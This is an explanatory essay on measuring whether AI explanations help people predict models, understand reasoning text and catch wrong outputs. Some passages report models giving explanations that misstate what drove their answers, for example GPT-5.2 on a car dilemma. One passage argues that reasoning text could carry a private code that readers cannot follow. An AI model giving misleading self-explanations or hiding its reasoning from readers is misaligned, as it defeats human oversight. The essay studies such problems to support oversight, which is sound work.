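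A year later, *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gave readers much more chance to learn. Its 173 participants studied models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake, a task on which people score about 60% and the models scored almost 90%. In each training example, participants guessed the model's output, saw the actual output and the review with words highlighted as an explanation, and then edited the review to try to lower the model's confidence. The output and highlights updated as they typed. A test example without explanations followed every two training examples, so participants had less to remember.

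Participants still could not predict the models. Average accuracy in the seven groups ranged from 53% to 61%, and no explanation significantly improved accuracy over the group without one. This was true even for a simple linear model, where the explanation showed the model's actual word weights.

The editing task produced a different result. Some participants studied BERT, a language model from 2018, with a list of the 40 words that a simpler model, trained to imitate BERT, associated most strongly with genuine or fake reviews. When tested without the list, their edits flipped BERT's output in 32% of reviews, compared with 12% in the group without explanations. Yet they were no better at predicting BERT's output. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few of a model's associations without working out how they combine into an output. Knowing a few words that push the model toward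 "fake" could be valuable to an auditor, and a prediction score alone would not have shown that participants had learned them.

### From scores to written explanations

Language models can explain their answers in sentences, and an explanation may imply how the model would answer many other questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) adapted counterfactual simulation in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* to test whether models answer as their explanations imply. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too.

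In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it answered that pork belly isn't. The explanation was coherent and gave relevant facts, but it misled the reader about how GPT-4 would answer the related question.

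For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write ten related questions. Human annotators then inferred the model's answer to each question, or marked the question as one the explanation doesn't settle. The researchers calculated two scores from the questions that the annotators could answer:

precision = share of questions on which the annotators' inference matches the model's answer

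generality = 1 − average similarity between the questions

The explanation "humans don't eat meat" scores higher on generality than "Muslims don't eat pork" because its implications are more varied. The two scores were almost uncorrelated.

Annotators at first disagreed about what counts as an implication. An explanation that compares the lifespans of monkeys and humans might suggest how the model would decide whether turtles outlive sharks, but it doesn't mention either animal. Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to judge what follows logically from the explanation and to use common knowledge only to fill gaps. These instructions defined the task more clearly but made it a less direct measure of what readers would spontaneously expect the model to do.

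On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision ranged from 77% to 84% across two models and two ways of eliciting explanations. When the researchers forced models to justify the answer they had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can detect very bad explanations. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (0.01). By comparison, two people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.39. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore do little to make the models more predictable.

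But Chen and colleagues didn't run a round without explanations. Annotators who know something about Morocco could infer many of GPT-4's answers about it without them, so we can't tell from a precision of 80% how much the explanations contributed.

### Does reading the explanation help? The Hong and Roth study

Hong and Roth restored the baseline by first testing participants without explanations. They recruited 28 student volunteers, most of whom regularly used language models, and tested them on 50 yes-or-no questions from the collection that Chen and colleagues had used. In the first phase, participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a changed version of the question. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, which was either reasoning written before the answer or a justification written after it.

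Each question came with seven changed versions. Language models wrote three of them freely, and the other four followed set patterns. The table shows how often participants predicted GPT-4 correctly, with 100 questions per type in each phase.

| How the question changed | Example | Without explanation | With explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversed assumption | France has a president, not a king | 36% | 40% |
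| Substituted word | "car" becomes "sports car" | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantity | "all birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | 84% |
| Added context | the animal is a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | | 58% | 58% |
| Overall | | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, a gain of two percentage points. (The seven figures for the second phase actually average 0.636, but the difference is too small to matter.) Hong and Roth give no interval for the gain. With 700 judgements in each phase, an approximate 95% interval is

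0.020 ± 1.96 × √(0.614 × 0.386 / 700 + 0.634 × 0.366 / 700) ≈ 0.02 ± 0.05

The true effect could therefore plausibly be anywhere from a three-point loss to a seven-point gain. The formula used for the invented sepsis trial gives a requirement of about 9,200 independent judgements per phase to detect a two-point gain with 80% power.

This calculation treats every judgement as independent, but judgements by the same person tend to resemble each other, which could widen the interval. Participants apparently saw the same questions in both phases, though, so comparing each prediction with its earlier counterpart could narrow the interval. The gain is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Even in a paired test, that would be significant only if fewer than about 60 predictions had changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

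Hong and Roth write in their abstract that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for both language models and humans, and in their conclusion they mention "measurable accuracy gains" in the human study. The data from human participants don't support either phrase. They are more accurate in the results section, where they call the improvements "modest and uneven", and they acknowledge in the limitations section that the study had little power to detect small effects. The differences between question types are also uncertain, because each gain was estimated from only 100 questions per phase and has an interval of at least ten points either way.

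Participants' confidence rose much more than their accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average confidence that they could work out the model's answer rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Some of this increase may come from seeing the questions a second time. Still, a reader who becomes much more confident but hardly more accurate is less able to tell when to check. If the same thing happened to nurses, a hospital that surveyed them about the explanations would get very misleading results.

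Participants' written comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the changed question. One explanation mentioned a national program that gives free or cheap lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to work out the model's answer to a question about guaranteed school lunches. In other cases, a persuasive detail misled people. One participant read that mail carriers have a safer job than some others and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how explanations can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

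### How the test goes wrong

If the changed question is nearly a paraphrase of the original, readers can predict the answer without help, and the explanation has little room to improve their score. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, adjust for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

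For Hong and Roth's participants this is 0.02 / 0.386, so the explanations removed about 5% of their errors. The adjusted result is still unreliable when a test is far too easy, because with so few errors to remove, a few lucky guesses change it a lot.

Changing the question too much can also leave readers without the information they need to predict the model's answer. Mayne and colleagues take an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is that a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. To predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, readers have to guess what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which isn't in the explanation. Random edits may also produce inputs that would never occur, such as the film "vibrant with devoid events". Mayne and colleagues avoid both problems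 by using pairs of real records that differ in at most two features, such as two heart patients who differ only in age.

Readers can also score fairly well by repeating the model's first answer. Across Hong and Roth's full set of questions, the model's answer stayed the same in roughly 54% of cases, and in about 65% when the change only added context. Their guidelines listed "same conditions, same answer" as a pattern that participants might use. Hase and Bansal removed this advantage by choosing edits so that the output changed half the time. Researchers who don't do this should at least report what a reader who always repeats the first answer would score. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations reduce this habit, but they measured it in language models acting as judges, not in their 28 participants.

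A third way to score well is to solve the task oneself, as a physician might when predicting the output of an accurate sepsis model. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, point out that it is hard to ensure people use the explanation and not their knowledge of the world. Telling people to predict the model's answer rather than the correct one helps, but they may have only their own knowledge to rely on. Hase and Bansal therefore included equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, so that anyone who always gave the true answer would score 50%. Arora and colleagues chose a task that people do poorly.

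*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses a stricter filter in tests where one language model predicts another. It keeps only the changed questions on which the two models disagree about the correct answer, so the predicting model cannot succeed by giving its own answer. Researchers could do the same with people by asking readers for their own answers first and scoring only the questions the model answers differently. Those questions would be unusually surprising, so the results would not show how well readers predict the model in ordinary use.

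Hase and Potts also keep separate counts of the explanations that turn a wrong prediction into a right one and those that do the reverse. This is worth copying, since a two-point gain could mean that explanations corrected two predictions in every hundred, or that they corrected 20 and made 18 others wrong.

Finally, the explanation may reveal the output. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original forward test, readers predict the model's output for the same input that the explanation is about. A LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability, so readers only have to read it off. Reasoning text often ends with the answer. Hase and Bansal prevented this by testing readers on different inputs from those explained, and Arora and colleagues prevented it by withholding the explanation until readers had guessed.

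### Good predictions and faithful explanations

If readers predict a model better with its explanations in a test that avoids these problems, the explanations may be faithful. Mayne and colleagues defend a version of this view, arguing that a faithful explanation should reveal the criteria a model uses and so help an observer predict what it does with similar inputs. They tested 18 language models on questions about health, business and ethics, and used five other language models to make the predictions. The models' explanations of their own answers produced normalised gains in prediction of 11% to 37%. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models standing in for human readers can predict without using the explanation.

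Failures in this kind of test can show that an explanation is misleading. In a dilemma about a self-driving car, GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that with equal numbers on both sides, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so its first answer did not come from a general principle of inaction. Between 5% and 15% of self-explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. These failures call for some caution, because a model that answers inconsistently will contradict some of its explanations by chance.

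Successes are harder to interpret, because an explanation can help readers predict a model without describing that model in particular. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The other model had no access to the first model's internal process, yet the normalised gain fell only from 30–36% to 28–33%. Mayne and colleagues emphasise that the model's own explanation was consistently better, and take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves.

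In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a follow-up on reading comprehension, Hong and Roth found the same pattern with a language model as the predictor. Reasoning text from Llama 3 raised the predictor's accuracy by 24.0 percentage points when it was predicting Llama 3, and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting other models. Much of the text's value seems to have come from information about the passage that any competent model would use, such as that the passage doesn't answer the question.

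Readers can also predict well with a wrong idea of how the model works. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, built an artificial classifier of time series, so they knew which part of each graph determined the classifier's output. They showed 200 people graphs with highlighting that overlapped with this part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the output for 20 more graphs. Those with 70% or 55% overlap did worse than those with fully correct highlighting, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Some participants who had predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier had used.

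A low score doesn't show that an explanation is unfaithful, either. Only some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted well above chance, even when the highlighting was fully correct. Chen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model's raw weights, which are a perfectly faithful account of what it computes, but which nobody can use to predict its answers.

Part of the disagreement with Mayne and colleagues is over how to define faithfulness. The gain measures faithfulness directly if the term means helping an observer predict a model's behaviour on similar inputs. If it means matching the process that produced the output, the gain is only indirect evidence, and its strength depends on the inputs tested. For example, the sepsis model had learned to rely on the time of the blood test. An explanation that cites the patient's low blood pressure might still help nurses predict the model's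 ratings for months, because patients whose blood is drawn at 3 a.m. are usually very ill. The test would show that the explanation was wrong only if it included a stable patient whose blood was drawn at 3 a.m. or a very sick one whose blood was drawn at noon.

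## Testing what readers think an explanation says

A nurse can predict a sepsis model's ratings well and still misread its explanations, for example by concluding that lowering a patient's lactate would reduce the patient's risk. Researchers can test for such mistakes directly by showing readers an explanation and asking them comprehension questions that have right answers.

### Three kinds of question

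In an invented example, a model rates one patient's risk at 0.84, and its average prediction is 0.20. A SHAP chart divides the difference into +0.30 for her lactate, +0.20 for her low blood pressure, +0.10 for her age and +0.04 for the time of her blood test. A language model also assesses her and writes reasoning text before giving its rating.

| What the question tests | Sample question | Right answer | Where the answer comes from |
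| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the explanation states | True, false or can't tell: lactate raised this patient's score more than her age did. | True | The chart |
| What it leaves open | True, false or can't tell: lactate matters more than age for most patients. | Can't tell | The definition of a SHAP score, which covers one patient |
| Which parts of it influenced the output | Which of these four sentences of the reasoning, if deleted, would change the rating? | Whichever one does | Running the model again without each sentence |

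Questions about whether an explanation influenced the answer only suit reasoning text. A language model processes its earlier sentences as it writes later ones, so any of them can affect the answer. Software computes a SHAP chart after the model produces its output, so the chart can't have influenced that output, and neither can a self-explanation written after the answer.

The first two kinds of question should look alike and offer the same three options, or readers will learn to spot the questions with no answer. Physicians may also answer from medical knowledge alone, as in prediction tests, so researchers should have some readers answer without the chart, or include patients for whom the ranking is surprising.

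### Conclusions that the explanation doesn't support

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, put questions of the first two kinds to 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The models rated a person's risk of a chronic disease from up to seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). They were a decision tree and a logistic regression, which are simple enough to explain exactly, so the researchers could rule out unfaithful explanations as the cause of any mistakes. Each participant saw four explanations:

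- Feature importance is a bar chart of how much the model relies on each measurement overall.
- A decision surface is a map of how one person's prediction changes as two measurements vary.
- A counterfactual gives the smallest change that would reverse one person's prediction.
- The model's structure is the tree or equation itself.

Every explanation came with a new disease and a new patient, so participants couldn't carry over what they had learned from the last one.

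According to one counterfactual explanation, a high-risk person would have been low-risk with a glucose of 150 and a BMI of 29. It follows that a BMI of 29 alone would not have been enough, because that would be a smaller change and the explanation gives the smallest one that works. The explanation doesn't show whether glucose and BMI are the two most influential measurements for this person, since it gives one way to get a different result and doesn't rank the measurements.

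The table shows the share of correct answers. The approximate figures follow from the paper's regression coefficients.

| Explanation | What it states | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model structure | 50% | about 27% |

Guessing among the three options would give 33% correct answers. For three of the four explanations, participants scored lower than that on questions the explanation left open, so they were drawing unsupported conclusions rather than guessing. For example, many inferred from a bar chart of overall importance that raising a person's BMI would raise the predicted risk, but the bars don't show whether a higher BMI raises or lowers it.

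They were also confident in these conclusions. On questions about what the explanation stated, confidence averaged 72 on a scale from 0 to 100 and accuracy averaged 64%, so participants were overconfident by about 8 points. On questions about what it left open, confidence averaged 67 and accuracy roughly 27%, so they were overconfident by about 40 points. People who answered these open questions wrongly were more confident than people who answered correctly, but the difference was significant only for feature importance and model structure, not for the other two explanations.

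Some of the low scores may come from reluctance to choose "cannot infer", which participants picked an average of 1.9 times in eight questions although it was right four times. People taking a paid survey may see choosing it as admitting defeat. A few questions unrelated to the explanation, such as whether the patient smokes, would be a useful control. Readers who answer "true" or "false" even to those are avoiding "cannot infer" rather than over-interpreting the chart.

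Xuan and colleagues also conclude that explanations which are easier to understand are more misleading, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants rated the decision surface and feature importance as the easiest to understand, and they did poorly on the questions those explanations left open. However, only the counterfactual differed significantly from the others on such questions, and each explanation had its own set, which may not have been equally hard.

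### Which sentences influenced the output

Reasoning text looks easy to follow because it is written in ordinary sentences and leads up to the answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentences a later sentence depends on.

To build the answer key, the researchers took a sentence from a model's reasoning (the target), deleted one earlier sentence, and had the model write the target again. If the new sentence meant something different, the target depended on the deleted one. They repeated this for every earlier sentence except the one immediately before the target, because a model that loses its last sentence writes that sentence again instead of the target. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new targets on a ten-point scale. Scores of 2 or lower counted as a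 change, scores of 8 or higher counted as no change, and the researchers dropped everything in between. They checked 200 of these ratings by hand and agreed with all of them.

The reasoning came from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solving 15 grade-school maths problems. Each question showed the problem, the reasoning up to the target, and four marked sentences, exactly one of which changed the target when deleted. As a hint, participants also saw the opening words of what the model wrote in place of the target.

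In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find his weekly total. The target is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four options are:

- A: an opening remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The hint is "So first, maybe I should find ...".

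The right answer is C, because it affected what the model did next. Without C, the model began planning a calculation instead of continuing to list the facts one at a time. Option B is tempting because it contains the fact that the target repeats, but the model could have taken that fact from the problem, which remains when B is deleted.

Eighty native English speakers with university degrees answered the same 50 questions, and the better scorers earned a bonus. The average score was 29.0%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Participants who had technical backgrounds, used AI often, or expected to do well did no better than the others, and taking longer over a question didn't help.

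Pooling their answers helped only a little. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option, and that option was right 40% of the time. (This figure is from the results section. The abstract gives 42%, which isn't a possible score on 25 questions.) Someone choosing at random would get 10 or more of 25 right about 7% of the time, so the improvement over guessing is uncertain. For an audit team, agreement among several readers about why a model wrote something is weak evidence that they are right.

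### Is the answer key at fault?

A low score could mean that readers misunderstand the reasoning, or that the answer key reflects accidents of wording that no sensible reader would predict. The sprint question gives some reason to suspect the answer key. Options C and D serve almost the same purpose, since in both the model announces that it will go through the problem in parts, yet deleting C changed the target and deleting D did not.

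The paper's appendix includes stranger questions. In a problem about the price of 16 glasses, the model reaches $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" That sentence depended on "Okay, let's see", at the very beginning. In a problem about a file download, the key sentence was "First, let me break down the problem into parts." When the researchers deleted it, the model wrote nearly the same thing, "Let me break it down step by step", in place of the target.

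These oddities probably arise because the model rewrote the target once per deletion, always choosing the most probable next word. Suppose a model is 51% likely to check its answer at some point and 49% likely to state the total (invented figures). Any small disturbance could make stating the total more likely, and the test would count this as full dependence. A deletion that cut the target's probability from 99% to 55% would matter far more, but the test would count it as no dependence.

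Other questions are harder to dismiss. In a problem about sheep, the target statement was that if Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has 4 times 20. This depended on "Seattle has 20 sheep," but most readers who agreed on an answer chose the sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. A careful reader could have noticed that the model repeated that fact just before the target, so deleting the earlier mention removed no information.

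The results for the two models are inconclusive. Participants got 37.8% right on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but only 20.9% on Qwen's. Guessing would score 25%, so something about Qwen's text drew them to the wrong sentences. They may have favoured factual sentences, which the problem usually repeats, over remarks such as "let me break this down", which appear only once. Whether that counts as misunderstanding the model depends on how one interprets the question.

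To make a better answer key, researchers could have the model rewrite the target perhaps a hundred times with each sentence and a hundred times without it, and keep only the questions where the deletion makes a large difference. They could also reword a sentence without changing its meaning. If that changes the target as much as deletion does, the target depends on the wording. Until someone does this, the 29% shows that readers can't predict the effects of deletions, but it doesn't show how badly they misunderstand the reasoning. Even so, an auditor who writes that a model refused a request *because of* an earlier sentence is making a claim about what would have happened without that sentence. Reading seems to be a poor way to establish such claims, and an auditor who can run the model can check them directly by deleting the sentence.

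Readable reasoning text may be hard to interpret because it could mean something different to the model than to a reader. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard each time. The whiteboard has to hold whatever the person needs to continue, but it needn't record the thinking done in between, and the person could write in a private code. Similarly, a program that computes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 could store each number with 10 added, as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and work just as well. The argument shows that such a code is possible, but it isn't evidence that the models in the experiment used one. An ordinary phrase acting as a cue would explain the result on the sprint question.

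### Displays that help people follow reasoning text

Reasoning text can be thousands of words long, and much of it is repeated checking. Two groups have built displays to make it easier to follow. They studied what readers can learn from the text, not which sentences influenced the output.

*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to divide DeepSeek-R1's reasoning into phases, such as defining the problem or checking the answer, and summarise each one. It shows the phases either as expandable blocks or along a timeline. Eighteen participants used the blocks, the timeline and the plain text in turn, with a different problem for each format, and answered questions about the reasoning.

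| Measure | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of summary of the model's strategy (median, 0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating the share of reasoning spent on checking (median, percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Found the step where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Judged correctly whether the answer was right | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

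The large improvement in the second row is the only comprehension result the researchers describe as significant, and only for the blocks. It is also the least informative, because both displays showed the share and participants just had to read it off. Participants had to find the step where the model became confident themselves, and they did worse at this with the timeline than with plain text. Two graders who didn't know which version each person had used rated the summaries written with the displays somewhat higher. With 18 participants, this is a promising result about summarising and not much more. Participants also reported a lower workload with the displays.

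ReasonDiag (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026, *When the Chain Breaks*) also marks suspected errors in red and draws lines from each one to the later steps that build on it. One user, a mathematics student, traced a wrong answer through 97 steps to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. Sixteen participants rated the system 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging correctness. But the researchers didn't score participants' answers or give anyone only the plain text, so the study can't support the paper's claim that the system works better than reading the text alone.

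The red marks need checking too. On 13 samples of reasoning that people had labelled by hand, the detector found an average of 80% of the errors in each sample, but on average only 31% of the sentences it flagged were errors. The researchers chose this balance deliberately because they judged a missed error to be worse for the user than a false alarm. Participants could quickly confirm factual mistakes using the evidence ReasonDiag supplied. They took longer to explain faulty inferences, and one participant said this still demanded a "fair amount of reasoning".

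ReasonDiag draws its connecting lines by prompting a language model to identify which earlier sentences each step relies on. The lines therefore show how the steps appear to depend on each other in the text, but not what would change if a sentence were deleted. They can help a reader check the argument, but an auditor who treats them as a diagram of the model's computation may be making the same mistake as the participants in the deletion experiment.

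### Why ratings can't replace these questions

Asking readers whether an explanation was clear would take much less work than testing them, but their answers wouldn't show whether they understood it. People often believe they understand something in far more depth than they do, a tendency that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. Xuan and colleagues cite a study by Michael Chromik and others that found the same illusion in people reading feature scores for single predictions.

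The ReTrace study shows that ratings can diverge widely from performance. Participants gave the displays a median usefulness rating of 8 out of 10, compared with 4 for plain text, and 17 of the 18 preferred a display. But the timeline made one of the questions harder, which the ratings alone would not have shown. Physicians' ratings can mislead too. In the eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues, physicians' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not correlate with how much they looked at it.

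Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, found that people's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they performed on the decisions they had just made. They also found that results on artificial tasks, such as predicting the AI's output, did not predict results on real decisions. Comprehension questions are also artificial tasks, and a nurse who answers them all correctly may still make poor decisions on the ward. The questions are therefore better for diagnosing why an explanation fails than for proving that it works.

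In the over-interpretation study, participants best understood the stated content of the explanations they rated easy. A low rating may therefore be a quick early warning that people can't read a chart, but a high rating doesn't show that they know the limits of the information it contains.

### Scoring confidence against accuracy

Confidence ratings become much more informative when researchers compare them with right answers. After each question, the reader states how likely their answer is to be right, from 0% to 100%. The simplest score is the one applied to the over-interpretation study above:

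overconfidence = average confidence − accuracy

This can hide errors that cancel out, such as too much confidence on hard questions and too little on easy ones. Calibration error avoids that by comparing confidence with accuracy separately at each level of confidence:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers at that level) × |confidence − accuracy at that level|

A reader has a calibration error of zero if their confidence matches their accuracy at every level, so that, for example, 70% of the answers they give at 70% confidence are right. Calibration error doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure that with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence is no better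 than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and an AUC of 1 means that every right answer received a higher rating than every wrong one.

Suppose two nurses each answer ten questions about an explanation and get seven right. Nurse A reports 70% confidence in every answer. Nurse B reports 90% confidence in the seven right answers and 70% in the three wrong ones.

| | Nurse A | Nurse B |
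| --- | --- | --- |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 14 points |
| Calibration error | 0 points | (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 70) = 28 points |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Nurse A is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings don't help identify which answers to check. Nurse B is too confident overall, but a colleague who rechecked every answer she rated below 90% would catch all three mistakes. The AUC is probably more important for a hospital that wants nurses to know when to ask for help. The over-interpretation study is also most worrying on this measure, because people who were wrong about what feature importance leaves open were more confident than those who were right. This suggests an AUC below 0.5, in which case rechecking only the least confident answers would miss many of the mistakes.

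Researchers can use the same scores to assess people's confidence in a model's answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's confidence, measured from the probabilities it assigned. People generally overestimated how accurate the answers were, and they were worse than the model at separating right answers from wrong ones. UC Irvine (2025), where Steyvers works, calls these differences the calibration gap and the discrimination gap. Both gaps narrowed for all three models tested when the researchers matched the type of explanation to the model's confidence, but people's calibration error generally stayed higher than the model's.

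Longer explanations also made people more confident, even when the extra length didn't improve their accuracy. Seeing explanations raised the confidence of Hong and Roth's participants far more than their accuracy, which may have been partly due to the amount of text. A trial that compares a one-line reason with a full paragraph should therefore include a third group that sees the one-line reason padded to the length of the paragraph. If that group is as confident as the readers of the full paragraph, the extra confidence came from the length of the text rather than its content.

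## Testing whether readers can tell right answers from wrong ones

A nurse can know exactly what a SHAP chart implies and still accept a rating she should have rejected. Error-detection tests measure how often readers approve a wrong answer or explanation, which is called a false acceptance. These tests come closer than comprehension questions to the job Article 14 gives human overseers, who must be able to disregard a system's output.

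### Scoring right and wrong outputs separately

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Gather outputs that include plenty of errors, and establish the right answer for each.
2. Randomly assign readers to see the outputs with or without the explanation.
3. Have each reader accept or reject each output.
4. For each group, report how often readers accepted the right outputs and how often they accepted the wrong ones.

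Suppose the invented sepsis trial, in which half of the model's ratings are wrong, produces these results:

| | Without the panel | With the panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right ratings accepted | 85% | 95% |
| Wrong ratings accepted | 50% | 75% |
| Accuracy in the trial (model right 50% of the time) | 67.5% | 60% |
| Accuracy on the ward (model right 90% of the time) | 81.5% | 88% |

Accuracy on the ward with the panel is (0.9 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.25) = 0.88. The hospital could truthfully say that the panel raises accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, even though clinicians now catch only 25% of the model's errors instead of 50%. With these acceptance rates, the panel raises accuracy whenever the model is right more than about 71% of the time. But a clinician who accepted every rating without reading the chart would score 90% on the ward, better than either group.

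For every 1,000 ratings on the ward, the panel would lead clinicians to accept 90 more right ones and 25 more wrong ones. Patients would be worse off if accepting a wrong rating did more than 3.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The hospital should also report acceptances of wrong "low" and wrong "high" ratings separately, because accepting a wrong "low" can leave sepsis untreated, while accepting a wrong "high" often means unnecessary antibiotics.

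### Discernment and willingness to accept

Readers may accept more right outputs because they have become better at recognising them, or because they have become readier to accept anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from research on radar in the 1950s, separates the two. It assumes that each rating gives the clinician some impression of how trustworthy it is. Right ratings give a better impression on average, but the impressions overlap, and the clinician accepts any rating that passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong ratings, in standard deviations:

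d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 85% becomes 1.04. In the example:

without the panel: d′ = 1.04 − 0 = 1.04

with the panel: d′ = 1.64 − 0.67 = 0.97

Sensitivity barely changes, but the threshold, which is minus the average of the two z values, drops from −0.52 to −1.16. A threshold of zero would mean no leaning toward accepting or rejecting answers. The panel has made clinicians more likely to accept an answer without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

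This conclusion depends partly on the assumption of bell curves. On a bell curve, going from 85% to 95% takes about as large a shift as going from 50% to 75%. Without that assumption, the gap between the two acceptance rates still falls from 35 points to 20, which would look like a serious loss of discernment. Researchers who doubt the assumption can collect confidence ratings and calculate an AUC, which doesn't need it. The estimate is also imprecise. With 35 clinicians per group and every judgement treated as independent, the 95% interval for the change in d′ would run from about −0.4 to +0.3.

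Accepting more of an AI's answers can be reasonable. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a hypothetical task on which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. A person who is unsure should accept the AI's answer, and it would be odd to call this overreliance even when the AI turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld would rather judge the reader's strategy than its outcome in each case.

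In the sepsis example, accepting every rating on the ward would score 90%. Clinicians without the panel could raise that to at most 90.2%, by rejecting only the few ratings that look worst. If d′ were 2, the best strategy would score 93%. So unless an explanation improves discernment, clinicians can add almost nothing to this model's overall accuracy, however willing they are to overrule it.

### Persuasive reasons

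Written explanations can produce a similar pattern in real experiments. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people recruited online to predict either whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a set amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70% of the time. Three of the four groups also read an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

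None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. But people who read the neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction. Across the explanation groups, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Marusich and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the result on accuracy. People agreed with the AI less often when its explanations were meant to be extremely persuasive than when they were neutral, perhaps because they found the persuasive ones unconvincing.

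*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, September 2026) describes an experiment from *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 real proposals for a social-impact competition, making 3,002 decisions with no AI, with an AI's recommendation, or with a recommendation and written reasons. Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. The written reasons increased compliance but did not improve decisions more than the recommendation alone did.

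According to the 2025 abstract, both AI groups outperformed people working alone, but Wright quotes a newer version in which only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. Wright also calls all 228 participants experienced evaluators, while the Harvard Business School AI Institute counts 72 experts and 156 non-experts. In both versions, adding reasons made people more likely to follow the AI but did not improve the quality of their decisions. Quality was measured by agreement with an expert panel, though, and nobody yet knows which of these early-stage ideas would have succeeded.

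Some screeners do seem to have used the AI's reasons to check its decisions. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), an earlier paper on the experiment, reports that screeners who engaged more closely with the AI's rejections on objective criteria overrode more of them, especially when they had explanations. This fits the idea that explanations can help readers who are already trying to verify an answer, but people who read closely may also be more sceptical to begin with.

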